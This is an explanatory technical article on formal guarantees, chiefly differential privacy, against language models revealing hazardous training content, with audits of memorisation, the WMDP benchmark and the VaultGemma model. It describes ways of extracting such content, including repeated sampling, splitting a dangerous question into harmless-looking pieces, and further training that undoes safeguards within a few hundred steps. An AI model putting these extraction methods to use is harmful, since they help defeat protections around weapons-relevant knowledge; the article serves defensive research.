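# Formal guarantees against a model revealing hazardous training content

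## What a guarantee against revealing training content would have to say

Large language models can reproduce some of the text they were trained on. Developers train them on enormous collections of websites, books, scientific papers and code. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a single model. A small part of such collections would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into the computers that run a power grid. Developers therefore filter models' inputs and outputs, train the models to refuse certain requests, and have people attack these safeguards. A failed attack is only mildly reassuring, because a better one may succeed.

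A formal guarantee replaces testing by attack with a proof. Under stated assumptions, the proof limits how likely a model is to produce some output, or how far its behaviour can depend on some piece of training material. Computer scientists devised most of these guarantees to keep models from revealing facts about individuals in their training data or from copying protected works. Hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm, whatever its wording or source, fits neither case well.

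### How a model stores and repeats text

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Top-k sampling instead draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and k is 40 in the sampling experiments described below.

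The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. For a particular 50-token continuation to appear once in a thousand tries, its tokens need a geometric average probability of about 0.87. Ordinary prose rarely comes near that, because several next words would do. When a model gives the tokens of a long training passage probabilities this high, it has probably memorised the passage, meaning that training has encoded it in the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) distinguishes memorisation from the narrower concept of extraction, which means getting the passage out through the model's output. A model can memorise a passage even if no known prompt makes the model produce it.

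For example, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B, an older model from Meta, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 0.1431 probability of producing the exact continuation, or about one time in seven. Greedy decoding missed it because the greedy text differed slightly from the book. Copies with small edits like this are called near-verbatim, to distinguish them from exact, or verbatim, copies. Counting only verbatim copies can badly understate how much of the book a reader would recognise.

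Memorisation is common enough to worry about. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that it can increase with model and dataset size, and that commercial models with safety measures still reproduce training text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that much of the memorisation in the Pythia research models happens near the beginning of training.

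### A string, a document, a piece of knowledge

Suppose the training data includes the service manual for a fictional machine, the Corvane press, and the manual contains the sentence "Turn the pressure dial to 4719 before starting." Protecting this material could mean quite different things.

The easiest target is the string, because a computer can check whether the output contains that sentence. The document is a larger target, since it includes every influence the manual had on the model, such as the effects of its other sentences and its unusual phrasing. The piece of knowledge, that the dial goes to 4719, can also appear outside the manual. A forum post may give the number in words, a repair course may have it as the answer to an exercise, and a French translation of the manual may contain it while sharing hardly a sentence with the original. Deleting the manual from the training data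 leaves all of these other sources in place.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) point out in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that copyright covers a work's particular expression but not its ideas, while a leaked medical diagnosis violates privacy however it is worded. They add that leaking a few bits of information can seriously breach privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright. Hazardous knowledge is like the diagnosis in that the wording doesn't matter and a few bits may contain the whole secret, but it usually has no single owner or record.

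### One prompt, many prompts, the weights

A bound on the probability that a single answer reveals a passage can give much weaker protection against repeated attempts. If a prompt produces the passage with probability p, then n independent tries produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, that probability is 0.63 after a thousand tries and 0.95 after about three thousand.

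Low enough probabilities do protect against repeated attempts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book could be extracted verbatim with near certainty within 100,000 tries per passage. For a passage with a probability of 10^−21 per try, a 95% chance of success would take about 3 × 10^21 tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second.

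A questioner can also ask several different questions, so that no single answer has to contain anything forbidden. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) study a user who asks for harmless-looking pieces and infers the dangerous answer from them. They measure success by comparing the user's belief in the right answer before and after the conversation. Limiting each output separately does not directly limit this change in belief.

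Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the exact probability of any text in one pass, without sampling, and can train the model further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that others had consistently undone tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred steps of further training. Their own stress tests ran for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. A guarantee about outputs does little against this kind of access. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose weights encoded the entire training set could satisfy their definition, as long as its outputs stayed away from the protected works. That may be adequate for copyright in a hosted service, but much less so for a weapons recipe in a file that anyone can download.

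### The inequality and its baseline

Most of the guarantees share one form. For an event such as "the output contains the manual's sentence" or "the output gives the setting",

Pr(event, with the material) ≤ factor × Pr(event, without the material) + failure term.

The probability on the right is the baseline, the chance that a model trained without the protected material produces the same output or reveals the same fact. The failure term, often zero, allows for rare cases in which the multiplicative bound does not hold. In differential privacy, a property of training procedures, the factor is e^ε and the failure term is δ. In near access-freeness, a property of a finished model's outputs, the factor is 2^k, where k is a number of bits.

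The bound depends on the baseline. If the manual is the only text that gives the Corvane setting, a model trained without it can do no better than guess among 10,000 four-digit numbers. With k = 5, the factor is 32, and the chance of a correct answer is at most 0.32%. With k = 10, it is at most about 10%. At about 13.3 bits, the limit reaches 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out.

A model is far less likely to produce a long passage by chance than a four-digit number. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimated how probable unseen prose can get by scoring books published after Llama 3.1 was trained, each by the same author as a book in the training data. After they removed quotations from older works, the most likely 50-token stretch in each new book had a probability between 10^−27 and 10^−21. Multiplying even the higher figure by 1,024 (ten bits) gives only about 10^−18. The same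 guarantee can therefore be very strong for a paragraph and weak for a four-digit number. Their baseline is a substitute, because they scored different text with the same model, while the inequality requires scoring the same text with a different model. Its great advantage is that it avoids training a large model twice.

A baseline can be high for harmless reasons. If the prompt contains a passage and asks for it to be repeated, a model that never trained on the passage will repeat it too. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open research model, with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 others, the model repeated both sets at the same rate. Short strings also raise the baseline, though by less, because a model can sometimes predict them without having memorized them. The base version of OLMo 2 32B correctly completed the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of Wikipedia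 passages from its training data and 1.84% of control passages written later, so predictability accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

A high baseline is dangerous when the knowledge is hazardous. If fifty other documents give the Corvane setting, a model trained without the manual will still answer 4719, and the inequality will hold with a factor of 1 even though the model reveals the setting. Because the bound is relative to the baseline, someone must also show that the baseline is low.

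### Two ways to measure the gap

Bounding the distance between two whole distributions can give the inequality for every event at once. One is the distribution of the model's answers to a prompt, and the other is that of a "safe model" trained without the protected material. Vyas and colleagues use two measures of distance. Both start with the base-2 logarithm of each possible output's probability under the model divided by its probability under the safe model. Maximum divergence is the largest of these logarithms. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is their average, weighted by how often the model produces each output.

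Suppose someone asks both models for the Corvane setting, and a few hints elsewhere in the data have raised the baseline to 1 in 100.

| Answer | Safe model | Model | Ratio | Log₂ of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| A wrong setting | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.86 | −0.22 |
| 4719 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 8 | 3 |

The maximum divergence between the two models is 3 bits. Their KL divergence is 0.50 × 0 + 0.42 × (−0.22) + 0.08 × 3, or about 0.15 bits, which is one-twentieth as large.

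With maximum divergence the inequality needs no failure term: the chance of 4719 is at most 2^3 × 0.01 = 0.08, which here is exactly right. Put 0.15 into the same formula and the limit comes out at about 0.011, which is false by a factor of seven. A KL guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption about how tightly the logarithms cluster around their average. Vyas and colleagues prove that if they stay within a fraction t of the average, except with probability δ, then

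Pr(event, model) ≤ 2^((1+t)k) × Pr(event, safe model) + δ.

In the example, the third row requires either a t large enough to bring the factor up to 8 or a δ of at least 0.08. An average can stay small despite large changes in rare outputs, and a dangerous answer may well be a rare output.

### Audits work from below

An audit attacks a model and measures how much training content it reveals. This gives a lower bound on the true leakage, while a guarantee gives an upper bound. A model may therefore leak much more than an audit finds, and it may leak nothing even when the guarantee's upper bound is high. If an audit finds more leakage than the guarantee allows, then the proof is wrong, its assumptions fail, or the software does not do what the proof describes.

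The 2026 estimate by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues is a good example of an audit. They gave OLMo 2 50 tokens from each of 10,000 sequences in the Wikipedia articles it was trained on, and estimated how likely it was to produce the next 50 with at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. They counted a sequence as extractable if the combined probability of all such near-copies was at least 0.001.

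That total can't be added up directly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even two substitutions in a 50-token passage allow more than 10^12 variants. Sampling could estimate it in principle, but a reliable estimate near the threshold would take around 100,000 samples per sequence. The paper's method, a form of beam search, extends each partial continuation with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results for the next step. The last step skips this pruning, which leaves up to 800 complete continuations with exactly known probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original gives a lower bound on the true total and takes about as much compute as 20 samples.

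For OLMo 2 32B, the search found 2.57% of the sequences extractable with edits allowed and 1.42% when counting only exact copies. Greedy decoding gave 1.62% and 0.61%, respectively. On 5,000 sequences from after the model's training, the rates stayed near zero, which is good evidence that the method was detecting memorisation.

In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* fell below the threshold when only exact copies counted but rose above it when near-copies counted too. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero under top-40 sampling, so a guarantee against verbatim reproduction could hold while the model still produced near-copies. In one case the difference from the original was a space beside a dash, and the model produced near-copies of that passage more than three-quarters of the time.

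All these figures are lower bounds, because the search can discard a near-copy before it is complete and starts only from the passage's own opening words, when another prompt might be more likely to produce the passage. One version of the algorithm also tracks an upper bound, which Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe as often loose. Even a tight upper bound would cover only one passage after one prompt, not everything a user might type.

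### The usual stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Counting copied text misses hazardous facts that a model reveals in different wording. Most researchers instead use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice exam that Li, Pan and colleagues built in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to measure hazardous knowledge and test methods of removing it. Papers from late 2026 such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still use it to test forgetting. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, and the rest concern computer security.

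Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues kept real weapons knowledge out of the questions by collecting precursors, neighbours and components of it, and by having experts flag anything sensitive for removal. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after an attempt to remove the knowledge from the models. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, at least for other multiple-choice questions.

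Open models do well. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* reports scores for four of them of between 78% and 86% on the biology part and between 64.6% and 76.5% on the chemistry part. Li and colleagues caution that although a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge, one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

Some of the score reflects clues in the answer options rather than knowledge. In a harmless example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model can correctly pick the can without seeing the question, because it is the only drink. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology part. When they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, 868 of the 1,273 questions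 remained.

A person misusing a model would have no answer options to choose from, and would still have work to do after getting an answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues for separately measuring finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, and warns against directly comparing written test results with laboratory results. WMDP is mainly relevant to finding information.

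The inequality is also weaker on questions with four options. A guesser has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, so any guarantee with a factor of 4 or more (two bits) is vacuous on such a question. If the baseline is the longest-answer rule instead, a factor of about 2.2 is enough to make the guarantee vacuous on average over the biology part. For the Corvane setting, asked as an open question with no hints in the data, the factor would have to reach 10,000. A guarantee could therefore limit a model's chance of stating the number unprompted without limiting its chance of picking the number out of four.

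## Differential privacy as a limit on one document's influence

A training procedure has differential privacy (DP) if adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any particular result only slightly. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 for analyzing private data. They were thinking of a record as a person's entry in a database, but a record can also be a page of a service manual.

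### The definition

Write M for the training procedure, which involves random choices, and M(D) for the model it produces from a dataset D. In the form used by Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

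S can be any set of models, such as all those that answer 4719 to a question about the Corvane setting. ε (epsilon) controls how much more likely one record can make that result. The factor e^ε is 1 when ε is 0, about 2.7 when ε is 1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 22,000 when ε is 10. δ (delta) is the failure term. The inequality holds for every such pair, so D and D′ can be swapped, and the same limit applies to removing a record as to adding one.

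δ has to be tiny. A procedure that picked one of N records at random and published it whole would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. To hide whether a record was in the data at all, Hayes and colleagues ask for a δ of at most 1/N and an ε of around 1.

### Training with clipped gradients and added noise

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight so that the model predicts the batch better. It then moves the weights slightly in that direction. One unusual example can affect this update much more than the others do. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard private training method, changes the step as follows.

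1. The program builds a batch by including each record independently with a small probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C until its length is C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σC, to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.
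5. It updates the weights with the noisy sum and starts again, for T steps in all.

After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most C. The noise has a similar spread, so someone who sees the noisy sum can't easily tell whether the record was included. Random sampling also helps, because any given record is missing from most batches.

Each step still reveals a little, and the developer has to track the total. Hayes and colleagues give the approximation ε ≈ q√(T log(1/δ))/σ. Quadrupling the number of steps, T, doubles ε, and doubling the noise, σ, halves it. In practice, developers use software to compute tighter values numerically.

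The privacy accounting is valid only if the software samples records the way the proof assumes. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most implementations shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, yet report the ε that independent sampling would give. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so the reported ε can overstate the protection.

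### Prompts, further training and released weights

The guarantee covers the weights, so it also covers anything computed from them. Computer scientists call this the post-processing property. Suppose someone downloads the model, sends it a million prompts and searches the answers for the manual's sentence. Success depends only on the weights and on the searcher's own methods and luck, so the inequality applies to it with the same ε and δ. The inequality also applies if someone trains the model further on other data, or thinks of a prompt that nobody has tried yet. In DP-SGD, the guarantee holds even against someone who watched the training, because the accounting assumes that all T noisy gradients become public.

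This is a big advantage over guarantees about outputs, which offer little protection once an attacker has the weights. It holds only if the private training comes first and later training does not use the protected record, since the model could then learn the record without the privacy protection. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) warns that private fine-tuning of an ordinary model leaves exposed whatever the model had already memorised in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

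The probability in the definition covers the random choices made in training as well as the random choice of words in an answer. The definition therefore allows a small share of training runs to produce a model that recites the manual every time. With δ = 1.1 × 10^−10, that share can be up to about one run in nine billion more than the baseline allows. A developer trains once and releases one model. Nobody can inspect that model and confirm that its training run avoided this outcome, but it very probably did.

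The randomness also has to stay secret. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) notes that if training were deterministic, someone who knew all the other records could train one model with a suspected record and one without it, and see which matched the released weights. An attacker who knew the random seed could do much the same.

### What ε = 2 means for a passage

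The table applies the inequality to a single answer when the Corvane setting appears in only one record. It uses ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10^−10, the values that Google reached for a real language model. For the prose passage, the baseline is 10^−21, the top of the range that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured for 50-token stretches of unseen books.

| What the model reveals | Baseline | Upper limit |
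|---|---|---|
| The setting, chosen from four options | 0.25 | none (1.85) |
| The setting, with hints in other records | 0.01 | 0.074 |
| The setting, with no hints | 0.0001 | 0.00074 |
| A 50-token passage of prose | 10^−21 | 1.1 × 10^−10 |

In the first three rows, the limit is effectively 7.4 times the baseline, because δ is too small to notice. The limit in the last row is almost entirely δ, since 7.4 times the baseline of 10^−21 is more than ten billion times smaller than δ. Once a passage's baseline falls below about 1.5 × 10^−11, making the passage longer or stranger hardly lowers the limit.

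Repeating the question raises the baseline but does not change the factor. A model that guesses settings at random has a 9.5% chance of giving 4719 at least once in a thousand answers, so the limit rises to about 70%. The passage stays protected over far more tries, with even a billion raising its limit only from 1.1 × 10^−10 to about 1.2 × 10^−10.

That figure applies to one record chosen in advance. For a developer worried about 10,000 hazardous passages, each in its own record, the limits add up to only about a one-in-a-million chance that the model reveals any of them. Over a web-scale dataset of some ten billion records, the δ terms add up to about 1, so the sum no longer rules out a leak somewhere.

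### Reconstructing the missing record

Privacy researchers usually choose ε to hide membership, meaning whether a record was in the training data. Membership hardly matters for hazardous material, because knowing that the manual was in the training set does no harm as long as nobody can extract the setting from the model. Extracting content is harder than detecting membership, so a larger ε may be enough to prevent it.

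Balle and colleagues worked out how much larger. Their attacker knows every training record except one, knows the training algorithm, and holds the weights. The missing record comes from a probability distribution that represents what the attacker already suspects. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of a good enough guess without looking at the model. If training is differentially private with δ = 0, the chance after looking at the model is at most

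γ = κ × e^ε.

The developer defines what counts as a good enough reconstruction, which need not reproduce the exact wording. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, an attacker with a photograph of a car as the target may want only the four digits of the licence plate, not the pixels around them. The same applies in the Corvane setting. With κ = 1/10,000, the limit is 0.074% at ε = 2 and 1.5% at ε = 5. At about ε = 9.2 it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. For a secret of 20 random digits, ε = 10 still gives a limit of about 2 × 10^−16. Balle and colleagues find that, in general, ε can grow with the number of dimensions of the record, provided it grows more slowly. The guarantee therefore suits a long protocol full of unpredictable detail much better than a short decisive fact.

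DP-SGD does not achieve δ = 0, so the paper also gives a version for Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an average of the probability ratio raised to a power α. A higher α gives more weight to extreme ratios. The limit becomes (κ × e^ε)^((α−1)/α). For the four-digit setting with ε = 2, it is 2.7% at α = 2 and 0.15% at α = 10, and it approaches the earlier 0.074% as α grows.

This version also shows that the floor set by δ comes partly from describing a training run with a single pair of numbers. The same run satisfies a whole family of (ε, δ) pairs, and a larger ε goes with a smaller δ. For runs that use every record at every step, choosing the best α for each secret gives

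γ = exp(−(√(ln(1/κ)) − √(T/(2σ²)))²),

which holds as long as the first square root is the larger one. If T/(2σ²) = 1, the limit is 1.6% for the four-digit setting and about 4 × 10^−16 for a passage with κ = 10^−21. The extra length of the passage now counts.

Hayes and colleagues tightened the bound again by skipping ε and comparing the two distributions of noisy gradients directly. They look for the event that is most likely when the record is included in training, among all events with probability at most κ when it is not. They tested this on image classifiers, giving the attacker a shortlist of ten images, one of which was in the training data, so blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time. At ε = 4, the simple formula gives no useful limit, since e^4 is about 55. Their bound was about 20% when each batch used 1% of the data and about 35% when it used 99%, and their best attack succeeded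 about 15% and 32% of the time. The bound is therefore close to the actual risk for these models, and two runs with the same ε and δ can carry quite different risks.

The experiments also suggest that a larger ε can preserve more quality. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier reached 61.9% accuracy at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, compared with 93.9% without privacy. However, only the last layer was trained privately, on top of a network that had already learned from a large public image collection. When hazardous text is mixed into the pretraining data, there is no such pretrained network to start from.

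A weakness of all these bounds is that κ depends on the most likely candidate. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, a 2025 critique of the approach, points out that κ can be very far from a real attack's chance of success without the model. Suppose 30% of Corvane presses keep the factory setting of 0000. Then κ is 0.3 and the bound is vacuous at ε = 2, even though an attack that recovered 4719 would be remarkable.

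### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained from scratch with DP-SGD and released openly in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as its ordinary Gemma 2 27B model. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 Google TPU chips, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an average batch of about 518,000 records. In total, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data. The team sampled records independently at random and padded or trimmed the batches to a fixed size, so the privacy accounting matches how the model was trained.

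The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software filled these sequences by packing short documents together and splitting long ones. A long service manual would therefore span several records, and the ε of 2 applies to each one separately. The mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and each repeated sequence counted as a new record. Several records together have only a weaker guarantee, known as group privacy. The guarantee also excludes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because Google reused one from earlier models that it had built without differential privacy.

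Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that in practice the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in just one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. The single-sequence claim is a fair summary when the fact is hard to guess, as the Corvane setting is. The guarantee is seriously limited for hazardous knowledge, which seldom appears in only one place.

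To check for memorisation, Google took about a million samples from the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. It found no exact copies and no outputs within an edit distance of 10%. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, showed detectable memorisation on the same test.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that the test had missed the passages most likely to be memorised, because a random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which models rarely memorise. They instead used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and are followed by the same text each time.

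| Model | Exact copies | Within 10% | Exact copies, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

The rate was only about 30% lower with private training. Some of that difference may not come from privacy, since Gemma 2 2B is twice VaultGemma's size and Llama has different training data. The result is consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for text that occurs in many records. A clean result on random samples therefore gives little assurance about text that many websites have copied.

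Differential privacy substantially reduced the model's performance. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare the model with an ordinary Gemma of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Their benchmarks include the ARC tests, which contain school science questions, TriviaQA, which has factual questions without answer options, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. The other benchmarks test common sense.

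| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| BoolQ | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google describes the private model's quality as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2 scores higher on three of the six tests they share. The private model trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, where it answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly. DP-SGD does not distinguish hazardous facts from harmless ones, so it makes all rare facts harder to learn and lowers factual accuracy.

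Google's model card for *vaultgemma 1b* described the model as, to the company's knowledge, the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first billion-parameter model trained this way, and no larger one appears to have followed.

### The price in compute, batch size and data

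Private training needs enormous batches because the added noise is much larger than any one record's contribution. At each step of VaultGemma's training, the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.614C to each of a billion weights. The noise vector has a length of roughly 19,000C, while a single record can contribute at most C. The noise stays the same size however many records are in the batch, so the solution is to add up the contributions of half a million records that point in roughly the same direction.

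Larger batches take more compute. Unless the dataset grows too, they also raise q, the chance that a given record is used in a step, which uses up the privacy budget faster. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured these tradeoffs by training models of 4 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They fitted a function that predicts the error from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size.

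For a given amount of compute, the best private model was far smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10^22 arithmetic operations, the optimal size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it. The rest of the compute goes into training on more text. The usual advice for ordinary models is 20 training tokens per parameter, but for private models with an ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma used about 53,000.

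With 100 million records and ε = 1, extra compute stops improving the model at around 10^20 operations and 114 million parameters. Further improvement requires more data or a weaker guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, 10^23 operations and an ε of about 10. VaultGemma reached ε = 2 at that size partly because its records were sequences rather than people, which gave it around 13 billion records. Protecting whole documents, or everything that one website published, would leave fewer records and so again require more data or a weaker guarantee.

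These experiments used small models that fill in blanked-out words, so applying the results to today's models is a large extrapolation. But when Google refitted the laws for VaultGemma, the predicted error was within 1% of the actual error. Less carefully chosen settings use 5 to 100 times as much compute to reach similar quality and privacy.

Clipping also makes training slower and more memory-intensive, because the program has to handle each record's gradient separately. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) used DP-SGD to train a 3-billion-parameter model to learn which of two answers people prefer. Training took six times as long as usual and needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory on each processor. Even with a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 16), the model picked the preferred answer only 55% of the time, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% for random guessing.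 In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) reduced the memory needed by estimating the length of each gradient instead of computing it exactly. They matched the usual private method's quality when fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model, but did not reduce the loss of quality caused by noise.

### A floor under the noise

Ertan and van Dijk proved that the noise can't be made arbitrarily small if the guarantee is to mean much. Picture an attacker who sees every noisy update and tries to tell whether a certain record was in the data. For someone who guesses blindly, the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses add up to 1. For one pass through the data in m updates, the theorem requires either

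σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln m)

or a best attacker whose two error rates add up to much less than 1, about 0.55 at most when m is 5,000. Larger datasets barely help, because the logarithm grows so slowly. The floor is about 0.24 for 5,000 updates and still 0.17 for 23 million. A similar result, weaker by a constant factor, holds for independent random sampling.

Even noise at the floor lowers accuracy. With that much noise, the accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 fell from 80.1% to 40.4% after ten passes, and that of a news article classifier fell from 91.4% to 82.6% after 25 passes. The floor is also only a minimum. On CIFAR-10, it corresponds to an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25.

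Larger batches reduce the accuracy lost to noise. With batches of 4,096, the image classifier lost about six points after 25 passes, though it had reached only 54.5% without noise. One pass through VaultGemma's data takes about 24,500 updates, which puts the theorem's floor near 0.22. The model's actual noise multiplier was 0.614, which is consistent with the theorem.

Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the attacker that the standard definition assumes, not to DP-SGD itself. Someone who downloads a model sees only the final weights, not the noisy updates that produced them. Hayes and colleagues cite proofs that, in some mathematically simple settings, the final model has a stronger guarantee than the full series of updates. A language model trained with less noise might therefore be safer than its ε suggests, but a developer who wants a proof has to add enough noise to protect against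 an attacker who saw every update.

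## Why protecting documents does not protect knowledge found in many of them

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 applies to one record, a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the Corvane setting appears in the service manual, a forum post and a repair course, the model's knowledge of it doesn't depend on any single record. Differential privacy still limits the combined effect of the three records, but the limit loosens exponentially with the number of records.

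### Adding up the records

Suppose m records contain the setting. Write P₀ for the probability that training on all of them produces a model that answers 4719, P₁ for the probability after removing one of them, and so on down to Pₘ, when none are left. Each dataset differs from the next by one record, so the definition applies at every step:

P₀ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ

P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₂ + δ

Substituting the second line into the first gives P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₂ + δ(1 + e^ε). Continuing to the last record turns the bracket into a geometric series, and the result is

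P₀ ≤ e^(mε) × Pₘ + δ(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is called group privacy. Suppose, for example, that other text reveals that the setting starts with a 4, so a model trained without the m records has a 1 in 1,000 chance of outputting it correctly. With ε = 2 and δ = 10^−10, the limits are as follows.

| Records | Factor | Failure term | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.0 × 10^−10 | 0.0074 |
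| 2 | 55 | 8.4 × 10^−10 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 403 | 6.3 × 10^−9 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 4.7 × 10^−8 | none (2.98) |
| 12 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 0.41 | none |
| 13 | 2.0 × 10^11 | 3.1 | none |

The bound is already vacuous at four records. For a long passage of prose, it stays informative with more records because the passage's baseline is so small. But at thirteen records the failure term alone exceeds 1, so the formula guarantees nothing about any output.

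A single document can take up several of these records. VaultGemma's training data could include seven copies, which give a factor of about 1.2 million. A long manual that repeats its setting in every chapter has the same problem.

Counting the records differently does not help either. If fifty documents give the setting, applying the inequality to the removal of one keeps the factor at 7.4 but leaves the baseline close to 1. Removing all fifty lowers the baseline but raises the factor to e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. To keep the factor for all fifty at 7.4, the developer would need an ε of 0.04 per record, which requires fifty times as much noise by the approximation in the previous section.

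### Tighter accounting

The formula gives a loose bound because it uses only one pair of numbers to describe the training procedure. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) starts from a common version that is even looser, with a failure term of m × e^(mε) × δ. With the values above, this term exceeds 1 at eleven records. This version also causes numerical problems. For a run of 2,000 steps with a 1% sampling rate and a noise multiplier of 1, a widely used software library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

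Ganesh's alternative calculates the group's effect on each training step, then combines the steps. If a batch contains j of the group's records, they can shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most j clipping lengths. With independent sampling, j follows a binomial distribution, so the calculation for each step only has to compare pure noise with noise plus a random shift of j clipping lengths. The resulting bound is exact for an attacker who sees every update, meaning that some dataset and training objective leak that much.

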